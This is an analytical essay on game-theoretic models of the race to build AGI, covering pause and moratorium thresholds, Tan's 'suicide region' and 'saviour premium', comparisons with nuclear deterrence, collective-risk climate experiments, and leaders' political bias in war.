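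From this the authors derive thresholds for *C*. Above its cooperation threshold, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses:

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1.

Above its unilateral threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races:

*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1.

Here *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost a state gets from racing, and *Q* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The *e* in these formulas is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The leader and the laggard have different values of *Q*, so there are four thresholds.

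For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and *Q* is one half. The cooperation threshold comes to 1.6 and the unilateral threshold to 8.9. The payoffs on either side of them look like this:

| Cost of disaster (*C*) | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Both pause, or both race |
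| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the first world Preemption, the second Trust and the third Safe Harmony. Trust covers costs from 1.6 to 8.9, and the case for pausing is much stronger at the high end of that range. At a cost of 2, a state should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below about 21%. At a cost of 5, it should pause unless it thinks that chance is above 80%.

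The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the rivals are unequal. If the gap is 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same pace. If the cost is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from a disaster. The laggard races, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of disaster is about 6%, all of it from the laggard.

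But a gap can also favor restraint. With this gap and a cost above 3.6, both states pause and no other outcome is stable. Equal rivals with a cost of 4, by contrast, could get stuck in a race that neither wants. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' finding that close races are more dangerous.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The thresholds move a long way when the inputs change. Each row below changes one assumption for the pair of equal rivals.

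| Assumption | Both race below this cost | Each pauses regardless above this cost |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 5% risk of disaster when racing | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% risk of disaster when racing | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the last two rows, a riskier race makes a mutual pause possible at a lower cost, but it also makes a mutual race much harder to rule out. This is because the same number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. A state that drops twice as many precautions gets twice the boost, so a state that pauses alone against such a rival is almost certain to lose. Nobody has measured whether danger and speed really go together like this.

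The 15% risk is itself an assumption. Roussel and colleagues call it evidence-based and cite surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, which covered more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But researchers in such surveys estimate the total danger of advanced AI, while the model depends on how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. The model also sets the danger of pausing at zero. This favors pausing, because racing would add less danger if a careful project carried some risk too.

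The word "moratorium" is also misleading, because when both states pause in the game, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and each has its usual chance of being the one. The delay doesn't reduce either state's payoff. Mutual pausing is therefore worth half the prize, on average, to each of two equal rivals, which is a large part of why it looks attractive. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but σ only makes the contest noisier, and the game has no outcome in which neither state succeeds.

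Roussel and colleagues also say that they depart from Armstrong and colleagues by letting the loss from disaster exceed the value of the prize. But only the differences between payoffs affect a choice, so making disaster worse is the same change as making rivals friendlier in the older model. For example, in a winner-takes-all race with *C* at 2, losing leaves a state 1 worse off than winning and disaster leaves it 3 worse off, which is equivalent to an enmity of one third in the older model. The new element is the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing, which makes a trust game possible.

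*The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the real world has crossed the threshold as a separate question. The paper does argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but a government can found a safety institute and still think that losing to its rival would be worse than a modest risk of disaster. The Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race after those institutes were founded.

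### If nobody ever builds it

A pause that ends in no superintelligence at all gives a different answer. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher published in August 2026, uses payoffs that are simple enough to check by hand. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. The winner of a race gets *W* and the loser gets −*W*. If the winner loses control, both get −*D*. A country that builds alone is certain to get there first, so with a probability *p* of losing control its expected payoff is

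(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.

This is below 0 when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), and then the game is a trust game.

The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear AGI think that building it is the same as "firing" it. A country that holds back and then discovers that its rival has built AGI has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The formula gives a threshold of 50% or more only if doom is no worse than victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

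At a 15% risk of doom, the essay's formula makes restraint stable only if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In Roussel and colleagues' game, the threshold at the same risk is only 1.6 times. Most of the difference comes from what happens after a pause. In the essay, a country that holds back gives up the prize for good, so racing alone takes it from nothing to everything. In Roussel and colleagues' game, it keeps a 50% chance of the prize, and racing raises this only to 82%. A selfish state is therefore much more likely to accept a temporary pause that ends in a safe system than a permanent ban.

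The philosophy teacher also correctly points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, so Ash's fear of defeat can't turn a trust game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the fear still matters. Suppose the risk of doom is 15%, winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a country should hold back as long as the chance that its rival is building is below 37%. If losing is worth −5, the limit drops to 16%. So Ash may be right about how frightened countries would act, even if the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma.

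In a passage the essay quotes, Aschenbrenner argues that any arms control deal would be unstable near superintelligence because "breakout" would be too easy. In a trust game, each country fears that its rival will break out, not that it will be tempted to do so itself. The philosophy teacher accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part. A treaty between two countries that were sure of each other would not strictly need enforcement.

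### Adding sabotage

All these games offer a choice between going fast and going slowly, but real rivals can also interfere with each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes that option in a model of the United States and China. Cooperation gives both countries the highest economic growth, but in the basic game each does best by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does.

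Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country's AI industry is worth 10 to it. If one country sabotages the other, the victim loses 6, while the attacker loses 1 in carrying out the sabotage and gains 3 from feeling safer. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 12 instead of 10, and one that answers sabotage with sabotage gets 6 instead of 4. Both therefore sabotage each other and end up with 6 each, though they would have had 10 each if neither had.

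Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which increases the competition. Repetition can restore restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but hurts it here. It makes both cooperation and endless mutual punishment possible, and which one follows depends on what each side has come to expect.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when he includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI whose aims differ from its makers') and the spread of dangerous systems. In the invented example, if a hostile race added more than 2 to each country's expected losses, sabotaging a peaceful rival would no longer be in either country's interest. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another RAND author, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive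 war.

### Beliefs that decide the game

These papers show which beliefs would put the United States and China in one game or another. Most of those beliefs are debatable, and none of the papers establishes which game the two countries are playing.

**How much the winner gains over the loser.** A smaller advantage makes restraint easier in all of these models except the essay's. In the essay's model the winner's gain always equals the loser's loss, but a smaller prize still lowers the threshold. An official who expects AGI to be useful to everyone who adopts it, like electricity, has little reason to cut corners for a few months' lead. CNAS (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. For someone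 who shares Aschenbrenner's expectations, racing looks like the better choice.

How much a leader would lose by pausing alone depends on how quickly a rival could pass it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower six months behind the leader that gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and takes twelve months to catch up instead of six. If that is roughly right, a leader could pause alone for a short time without being passed. But the numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements of either country, and a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in about four months. Gan also finds that mutual racing remains stable even when both countries would gain from pausing.

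Whether a state should race a rival that is already racing depends partly on whether its own project adds danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racing country adds none, so racing is always the best reply to a racer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a second racer does add danger, because the winner is then sure to have cut corners. If the harm from a disaster would be great enough, a state pauses even when its rival doesn't. The August essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom, but its author noted in a comment that if the loser's AI can too, each extra project brings a new chance of disaster. If that risk is high enough, holding back is the only stable choice.

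The essay lists what some of the people closest to the decision have said about the risk of disaster. Amodei and Elon Musk have put it at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. At 10%, under the essay's formula, restraint is stable for anyone who thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Most people who take doom to mean extinction would probably think it is that bad. But a probability from a company's chief executive isn't a state's estimate, and none of these people has said how bad they think second place would be.

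**How soon AGI will arrive, and whether each side can react.** The threat of retaliation supports restraint only while there is still time to retaliate, so a change in beliefs about when AGI will arrive can undo an agreement even if nothing else changes. Two governments that think AGI is twenty years away have time to wait and see whether the other cheats. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) identifies three conditions under which cooperation can last in a repeated race: affordable verification, credible punishment, and enough benefit from shared knowledge to outweigh what a country gains by keeping its discoveries to itself.

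The last belief is about the rival, and it is the hardest to change from outside. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards alike, which they name as a limitation. Suppose instead that two equal states are in Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all race. One thinks the harm from a disaster would be twice the value of the prize, and the other thinks it would only equal the prize. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state would pause if its rival shared its fears, but against this rival its best reply is to race too, unless it thinks the harm would be more than 8.9 times the value of the prize.

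## Does a worse disaster make restraint more likely?

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control can make a moratorium serve rivals' own interests. They rely on the intuitive idea that rivals would be more careful with a system that might kill everyone than with one that might cause a recession. Tan argues that this idea fails for AGI. In his model, once a race is under way, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on whether the rivals go ahead.

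### How the disaster cancels out

Two players can each deploy an AGI system, and the game ends when one of them does. The one that deploys, the leader, pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *s*, and then it yields a prize *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *k*. If the system isn't safe, each player loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *k*)*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

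follower: *ksV* − (1 − *s*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *s*)*D*, is in both lines. A player choosing between leading and following cares only about the difference, so the loss drops out, and leading is better when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*k*)*s*).

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it lowers the leader's payoff by 10, and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is then better than following if the prize exceeds 12.5, whether a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 1,000 or 10,000. With a prize of 100, the leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200 if the disaster loss is 1,000. If the loss is 10,000, they are −1,930 and −2,000, so leading is better by 70 in both cases.

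The size of the disaster does affect whether the leader can expect to gain by deploying. In the example, the prize must exceed 262.5 if the disaster means a loss of 1,000, or 2,512.5 if it means a loss of 10,000. When the prize is between 12.5 and that threshold, a rational player deploys despite expecting a loss, because following would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Tan stresses that the region widens as the disaster gets worse. In the model, this happens because more of the rivals' deployments become bad bets. The worse disaster causes no extra deployments, since the rivals deploy for the same prizes as before.

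The probability of disaster still affects the decision, because an unsafe system yields no prize. If the chance of a safe system is 20% instead of 80%, the prize has to exceed 50 instead of 12.5 for leading to be better than following. But this restrains developers only weakly. Tan assumes that a system deployed without any safety research is almost certain to fail, and that research improves the odds. Suppose that research halves the remaining risk every year, the prize stays at 100 and a disaster causes a loss of 1,000. Leading becomes better than following after about eight weeks, when the chance of disaster is still 90%. A developer with no rival would wait at least 3.6 years, until the risk was about 8%. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait at least 4.5 years, until it was about 4%.

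Tan lists as a limitation the assumption that both players lose the same amount in a disaster, but the result doesn't depend on it. Each player compares its own payoffs, so its own loss cancels even if the rival's is larger or smaller. The result does depend on the risk being the same no matter who deploys.

Tan places the present race between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but he doesn't estimate the size of the prize, the severity of the disaster or the odds. His evidence is that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning about extinction. That fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the people in charge didn't believe the warnings, or thought the risk was small and the profits large.

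### Players who trust only themselves

Many AI developers say they are racing because someone less careful would otherwise win. If a player thinks its own system has a chance *s* of being safe and its rival's has a lower chance *r*, the advantage of leading over following (with no share for the follower) becomes

*sV* − *I* + (*s* − *r*)*D*.

The cost of the disaster matters again here, but a higher cost now favours deployment. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. With a prize of 100, leading is better by 170 if the disaster costs 1,000 and by 1,070 if it costs 10,000. The player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying a less safe system. Tan calls this added incentive the "saviour premium".

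He sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier, where it can influence the industry's safety standards, and in Elon Musk's presentation of his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. A company that only wanted to win would have good reason to say the same, so these statements are weak evidence of motive. But the mechanism requires only that each player sincerely believe it is the safer one, even though at least one of them must be wrong. The more each then fears the disaster, the more reason it has to hurry.

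This is also why Tan expects little from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that many people hope would make rivals more cautious. In his model, a warning shot only makes players think a full disaster would be worse. That has no effect if they think they are equally safe, and it speeds up the race if each thinks the other is careless. Tan also cites a separate effect found by the economists Growiec and Prettner: when people think extinction is more likely, they become more impatient and invest less in preventing it.

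### The step that decides it

In Tan's comparison, a player that doesn't deploy becomes the follower, and the follower's payoff includes the disaster only because the rival then deploys instead. Nothing a player does can remove the danger. Tan acknowledges this when he contrasts his model with the one by Abraham and colleagues. In their model both countries can still choose not to speed up, while in his the opponent's acceleration is "the default".

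Suppose instead that both players can wait. If both do, the world stays as it is, which is worth 0 to each. The prize is still 100, the cost 10 and the chance of a safe system 80%. If both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first, and only the first bears the cost. The numbers below are one player's payoffs.

| Cost of disaster to each | Both wait | Deploys alone | Waits while the rival deploys | Both try to deploy | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below |
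|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 10 | −60 | −25 | never |
| 1,000 | 0 | −130 | −200 | −165 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0 | −1,930 | −2,000 | −1,965 | 98% |

The size of the disaster now determines which game the players are in. Below 350, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game that favours deploying even more. Above 350, it is a trust game, in which joint waiting is stable. As in Abraham and colleagues' game, a worse disaster also means that a player needs less confidence that its rival will wait for waiting to make sense.

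Tan's case is still in the table. If a player is certain that its rival will deploy, it compares −200 with −165, or −2,000 with −1,965, and the difference is 35 both times. So the algebra is right, but it describes only a player who has given up on the rival. (The difference is 35 and not 70 because a player that tries to deploy now succeeds only half the time.)

The saviour premium is also less alarming when both players can wait, but it doesn't go away. Suppose a player thinks its rival's system is only 70% likely to be safe. It should wait if the chance that the rival deploys is below a certain limit, which is about 60% when the disaster is a loss of 1,000 and 78% when it is a loss of 10,000. The limit never rises above 80%, however bad the disaster is. A player that distrusts its rival's engineering therefore still needs assurance that the rival will wait, even if the disaster would be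 much worse.

Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this reading. He writes that if a player were confident its rival was years from deploying, it could ignore the pressure to move first and weigh the risk on its merits. He doubts that this would last once both were close to finishing.

Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion partly because both states in their model can pause. They also make the danger depend on who wins, so a state that pauses lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12% even if an equal rival races. Because of this small reduction, the severity of a disaster matters in their model even when the rival is sure to race.

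The right assumption depends on how much time is left. If a government learns that its rival will switch on a finished system tonight, Tan's comparison is close to the truth. But when a government is planning the next three years, its rival's choice isn't fixed yet and depends partly on what the rival expects in return. A warning shot could help at that stage. It would raise each side's estimate of the damage, and each side would know that the other had seen it too.

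### Why nuclear weapons are different

Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear first strike, where costlier retaliation raises the prize needed to justify an attack. With an 80% chance of disarming the enemy and a cost of 10, the prize has to exceed 262.5 if retaliation would cost 1,000, and 2,512.5 if it would cost 10,000. These thresholds are also the upper limits of the suicide region in the AGI race. Below them, both the attacker and the AGI developer expect to lose by acting, but they behave differently because waiting is worth 0 in the nuclear case and −200 or −2,000 in Tan's AGI race.

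One reason waiting is much safer with nuclear weapons is that, as Hunter Ash points out, a country can build them without using them. A country that fears falling behind can therefore catch up without causing the disaster. With AGI, using the system brings both the benefits and the danger. A state that has AGI but keeps it switched off gets no economic growth or military advantage from it. If developers could finish a system, test it safely and then leave it unused, AGI would be more like a nuclear weapon.

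In a nuclear war, retaliation harms the attacker too, so restraint helps protect a country. But a loss of control over AGI would harm careful and careless countries alike. A country trailing in AGI development also can't deter an accident by threatening to punish it, since the accident would already have harmed everyone.

Finally, nuclear powers start from non-use. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In a calm year, a nuclear-armed government may think there is far less than a 1% chance that its rival will attack tomorrow. In a trust game, a belief like that is enough to keep both sides waiting. AI developers, by contrast, see their rivals train larger systems every year, so each has good reason to think there is more than a 79% chance that the others will go ahead. A pair of nuclear rivals and a pair of AI rivals could therefore have identical payoffs and still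 end up in different stable outcomes, because they began with different expectations.

However, a nuclear crisis can start to resemble Tan's race. If a government is sure that an attack is coming and expects the same damage whether it strikes first or second, that damage doesn't affect its choice either, and any small advantage from striking first will determine what it does.

### Groups that lose everything together

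People may not behave like the players in these tables. Researchers can't run experiments with real extinction, so they have run small-scale versions with money, in which a group loses its savings unless its members pay enough to prevent the loss. These games test whether people who can all hold back, and who would all suffer from a disaster, respond to the size of the danger. They offer little evidence about the pull of first-mover advantage, because no player can win a prize by beating the others.

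*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the standard design. Groups of six students played ten rounds, and each student started with €40. In each round, every player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account held at least €120 at the end, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version.

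| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

So a greater danger did make success more likely. The failures at 10% are easy to explain because paying was a bad deal, and at 50% it was at best an even one. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because half the groups failed even though paying was worth five times as much as not paying. Some players also had a reason to pay beyond their own money. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reused the design, the money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

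With a 90% risk, this is a trust game, because paying makes sense only if the others pay too. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames the failures almost entirely on the ban on talking and shows that even a simple treaty would work. If all six players agreed to pay €20 and one dropped out, the other five would do best to pay only €84 between them, so the group would miss the target unless the dropout paid the last €36. The dropout would end up with €4, instead of the €20 they would have kept by staying in. The fear of disaster therefore enforces the treaty without any need for punishment.

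Longer games give a better idea of how much the size of the risk matters. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online game that 286 people played for 30 days. Players were sorted into new groups of six every day. Each player got 100 points, and the group had to contribute 300 in total to be safe. The risk of loss was 90% for half of the game and 60% for the other half. Groups reached the target 75% of the time at the higher risk and 48% at the lower one.

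In both halves, players could expect to keep more if their group met the target than if nobody paid. A player who paid 50 points kept 50 in a successful group, compared with an expected 40 if nobody paid at a 60% risk, or 10 at a 90% risk. The smaller margin at 60% may have left players less sure that others would pay. Payments averaged 52 points at 90% and 48 at 60%, but groups needed an average of 50, so this small drop was enough to make many of them fail.

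When the risk rose, players paid more immediately, but when it fell, they cut back slowly. Szekely and colleagues attribute this to social norms, which were stronger when the risk was higher. They measured these norms by asking players every day what they expected others to pay and what they thought others approved of.

Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment in June 2020 with 293 new people from the same Spanish population. They expected the pandemic to make people more cooperative, but payments and success rates were about the same as in 2018. This makes the original result more believable. It is also weak evidence against the hope that experiencing one disaster makes people more likely to cooperate against another, although a month of small payments may be a poor way to detect such an effect.

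### Talking, and who can afford to pay

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested communication directly, with 240 students in 40 groups and a 50% risk of loss. A computer made the payments for the first three of the ten rounds. In the equal version, it took €2 a round from every player. In the unequal version, it took €4 a round from three "poor" players, leaving them with €28 each, and nothing from three "rich" players, who kept €40 each. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they meant to pay.

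| Groups that reached the target | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Most players did roughly what they had announced. Inequality seems to have made groups less likely to succeed, but with so few groups the evidence is thin. If it made no difference, a gap as large as five successes to two would still occur by chance about one time in three. In the successful unequal groups, the rich paid enough extra to bring everyone's total to around €20. They also started early, paying an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should pay more.

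Five of the equal groups without announcements succeeded, compared with one of Milinski and colleagues' groups at the same 50% risk. The students and laboratory were different, but the forced payments at the start probably explain part of the gap. Once each player had paid €6, they could expect to keep €17 if everyone stopped paying and €20 if everyone carried on, so carrying on had become the better deal. Restraint can be easier to maintain than to start, which is part of what protects nuclear non-use.

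Richer communication also helps. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could share their mood and expectations got better results, even in culturally mixed groups. The gain came from cooperative players who kept contributing when the group fell behind, while committed free riders did not respond.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

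The largest effect in this research comes from hiding how much players must pay to be safe, while leaving the disaster just as bad. Players in the games above knew this amount. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) did not tell some of their 400 students the amount.

In groups of ten, each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding. In other versions of the game, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the safe number of chips was uncertain (100 to 200), or both were. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had paid. Ten groups played each version.

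| What players didn't know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The safe number of chips | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when players didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but every group failed when players didn't know where it would start. In the two versions where players knew the starting point, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In the other two, most bought fewer than they had pledged. They discussed higher targets than players in the first two versions but bought half as many chips.

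The incentives explain the collapse. With a known line of 150, a player whose nine partners have each bought 15 chips can spend €6 to save €15. With an uncertain line, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. The player who buys it gains 1% of €15, plus the €0.05 that each player receives for every chip, or €0.20 in all. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player won't buy it, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together. The uncertain line therefore makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again instead of a trust game.

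A worse disaster could still lead the group to cooperate, but the loss would have to exceed €95 for an expensive chip to be worth its price to the buyer. That is more than six times the €15 loss in the experiment, and more money than any player had. Less uncertainty about the threshold would also work, but with the €15 loss, the uncertainty would have to cover a range of about 16 chips or fewer, instead of 100. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds on one side of such a dividing line and fails on the other, and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

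The two groups that failed with a known line failed because one member of each bought far fewer chips than pledged. A group that aims for exactly the safe amount fails if even one member defects. A pause on AGI that depended on every leading developer would have the same weakness.

The players were students playing for small sums, and they each decided for themselves, while governments decide through officials who answer to others. The players could also survive the loss they faced. Still, the difference between 18 successes in 20 and none in 20 is far too large to be luck, and the logic behind it doesn't depend on the players being students or on climate change, which Barrett and Dannenberg never mentioned to them.

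The result has uncomfortable implications for nuclear weapons and AGI. Everyone can see the line between using no nuclear weapons and using one, even though estimates of the damage beyond it vary enormously. But AGI developers don't know which level of capability would make a system impossible to control, and each step adds a little risk for everyone while benefiting whoever takes it. A selfish developer can agree that the disaster would be unbounded, sign a statement saying so, and still judge that the next model probably won't cause it.

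## What happens when a few take the gains and everyone bears the loss?

A developer who thinks the next model probably won't cause a disaster may also have a private reason to build it, because much of the gain from success goes to the developer and nearly all of the loss from a disaster falls on other people. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of giving the world a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 2,000. Its expected value to the world is 90 − 200 = −110. But if the developer receives 20% of the gain and bears 1% of the loss, they gain 20 from success and lose 20 in a disaster. Their expected value is 18 − 2 = 16, so they go ahead.

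The person deciding may understand the danger perfectly well. The world as a whole should refuse this project if the risk of disaster is above about 4.8%, or one in 21, but out of self-interest he should accept any risk below 50%. The two thresholds differ only because his share of the gain is 20 times his share of the loss. Someone who received 2% of the gain and bore 0.1% of the loss would make the same choice.

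The ratio also gets worse as the disaster grows. A selfish person can lose only his own life and everything he owns, however many others die. If a loss of 20 is everything he has, he still loses 20 in a disaster ten times as large. The world's expected loss rises from 110 to 1,910, while his expected gain stays at 16. In a trust game, a worse disaster makes restraint easier because each player's own loss grows with it, but that stops once the loss reaches this cap.

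### Leaders who profit from a war their country loses

Economists call this an agency problem: one person decides for a group without facing the group's gains and losses. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, applied the idea to war. In their model, war costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, whoever wins, and the winner also takes a fraction *G* of the loser's wealth. One person decides for each country, perhaps a monarch, a general or the median voter. That person holds a share *a* of the country's wealth and would get a share *a*′ of anything the country won. Jackson and Morelli define the leader's political bias as

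*B* = *a*′ / *a*.

A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country would. A leader with a bias of 3 counts each unit of spoils three times as heavily as each unit of losses. Glory or power can create bias as well as money. It can also fall below 1, for example if a democratic leader expects to lose office after a defeat and therefore fears defeat more than the country does. If *p* is the chance of winning, a leader wants war when

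*B* × *p* × *G* × (rival's wealth) > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × (own wealth).

In one of their examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. *C* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.4, so war destroys 10 of each country's wealth and moves 40 from the loser to the winner. Each country expects to lose 10 by fighting, but a leader still wants to attack if his bias is above 1.5. With a bias of 3, he values the expected spoils of 20 at 60, which is more than the expected losses of 30.

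The other country can try to buy him off with money, territory or trade concessions. If its own leader has a bias of 1, he will offer up to 10, because his country would lose 10 on average in a war. With these numbers, a leader with bias *B* will accept any offer worth at least 20 − 30/*B*.

| Bias of the leader who wants war | Smallest payment he accepts | If the rival leader's bias is 1 (pays up to 10) | If the rival leader's bias is 1.2 (pays up to 6) |
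|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Peace | Peace |
| 3 | 10 | Peace, only just | War |
| 5 | 14 | War | War |

In this model, two leaders with a bias of 1 never fight if they can pay each other and the recipient keeps his word. As Fearon argued, war destroys wealth, so some bargain is better for both countries than fighting. Bias can rule out such a bargain even when both leaders know each other's strength and would keep their promises.

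Peace costs more if the recipient might attack after he has been paid. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the aggressive leader has a bias of 4, and *C* and *G* are both 0.1. A payment of 1.25 would be enough if he kept his promises. Otherwise, it has to be at least 6.25, so that he has enough to lose by fighting. But a payment of 10 is too large, because it raises his chance of winning from a half to three quarters, and he attacks. A payment of 8 hardly changes the odds, and he stays at peace.

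Nuclear weapons make *C*, the share of wealth that war destroys, much larger than *G*, the share of the loser's wealth that the winner can take. For two equal countries with even odds, a leader wants war only if his bias is above 1 + 2*C*/*G*. If war destroys half of each country's wealth and the winner can take a tenth of what the loser had, that threshold is 11. Few leaders have a bias that large in ordinary times. But *a*, which measures what the leader has at risk, is close to zero for a leader who expects to lose everything anyway, so his bias has no upper limit.

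Even so, the rival could probably buy off such a leader. In the same example, the reckless leader would accept a payment of 5, and a rival leader with a bias of 1 would pay up to 50. A reckless enough leader may therefore collect payments without fighting. Jackson and Morelli suggest this fits some interpretations of North Korea's behaviour, though they add that its dictator also has security concerns.

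Citizens might even prefer a biased leader. In the first example, a leader with a bias of 2.5 would extract a payment of 8 from an unbiased rival. But if both countries choose such leaders, they go to war and each expects to lose 10. Choosing a leader is then a game of Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove. Jackson and Morelli also find that countries will sometimes end up at war if they must choose their leaders before they know how much a conquest would be worth.

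### Who can remove the leader

Selectorate theory offers one explanation of why some leaders' interests are closer to their country's than other leaders' are. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* argues that leaders with a small coalition give their supporters private rewards and neglect public goods, while leaders with a large one have to rely on good policy. If a ruler has 1,000 units to spend on his supporters and needs a hundred generals and officials, each can get 10. If he needs a million voters, each can get only 0.001, so they will care far more about whether he keeps them out of a ruinous war. When the selectorate is large, many people could take a supporter's place, so supporters stay loyal even to a leader who does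 little for them because they fear being left out of the next coalition.

In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow and colleagues used the theory to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. A leader with a large coalition stays in power only if his policies succeed, so he puts extra resources into any war he fights, which makes his country an unattractive target. The same researchers later tested the theory on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. Leaders with large coalitions were less willing to fight unless the odds of victory were overwhelming, while leaders with small coalitions did not show this caution.

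Arena and Nicoletti (2014) object that the theory predicts peace between democracies only with a few added modelling choices that its core assumptions don't justify. They also doubt that leaders with large coalitions must rely on public goods. Such leaders might do as well with club goods, which benefit only one group, such as a party's voters. A large coalition therefore doesn't guarantee that a leader will work hard to prevent a global disaster.

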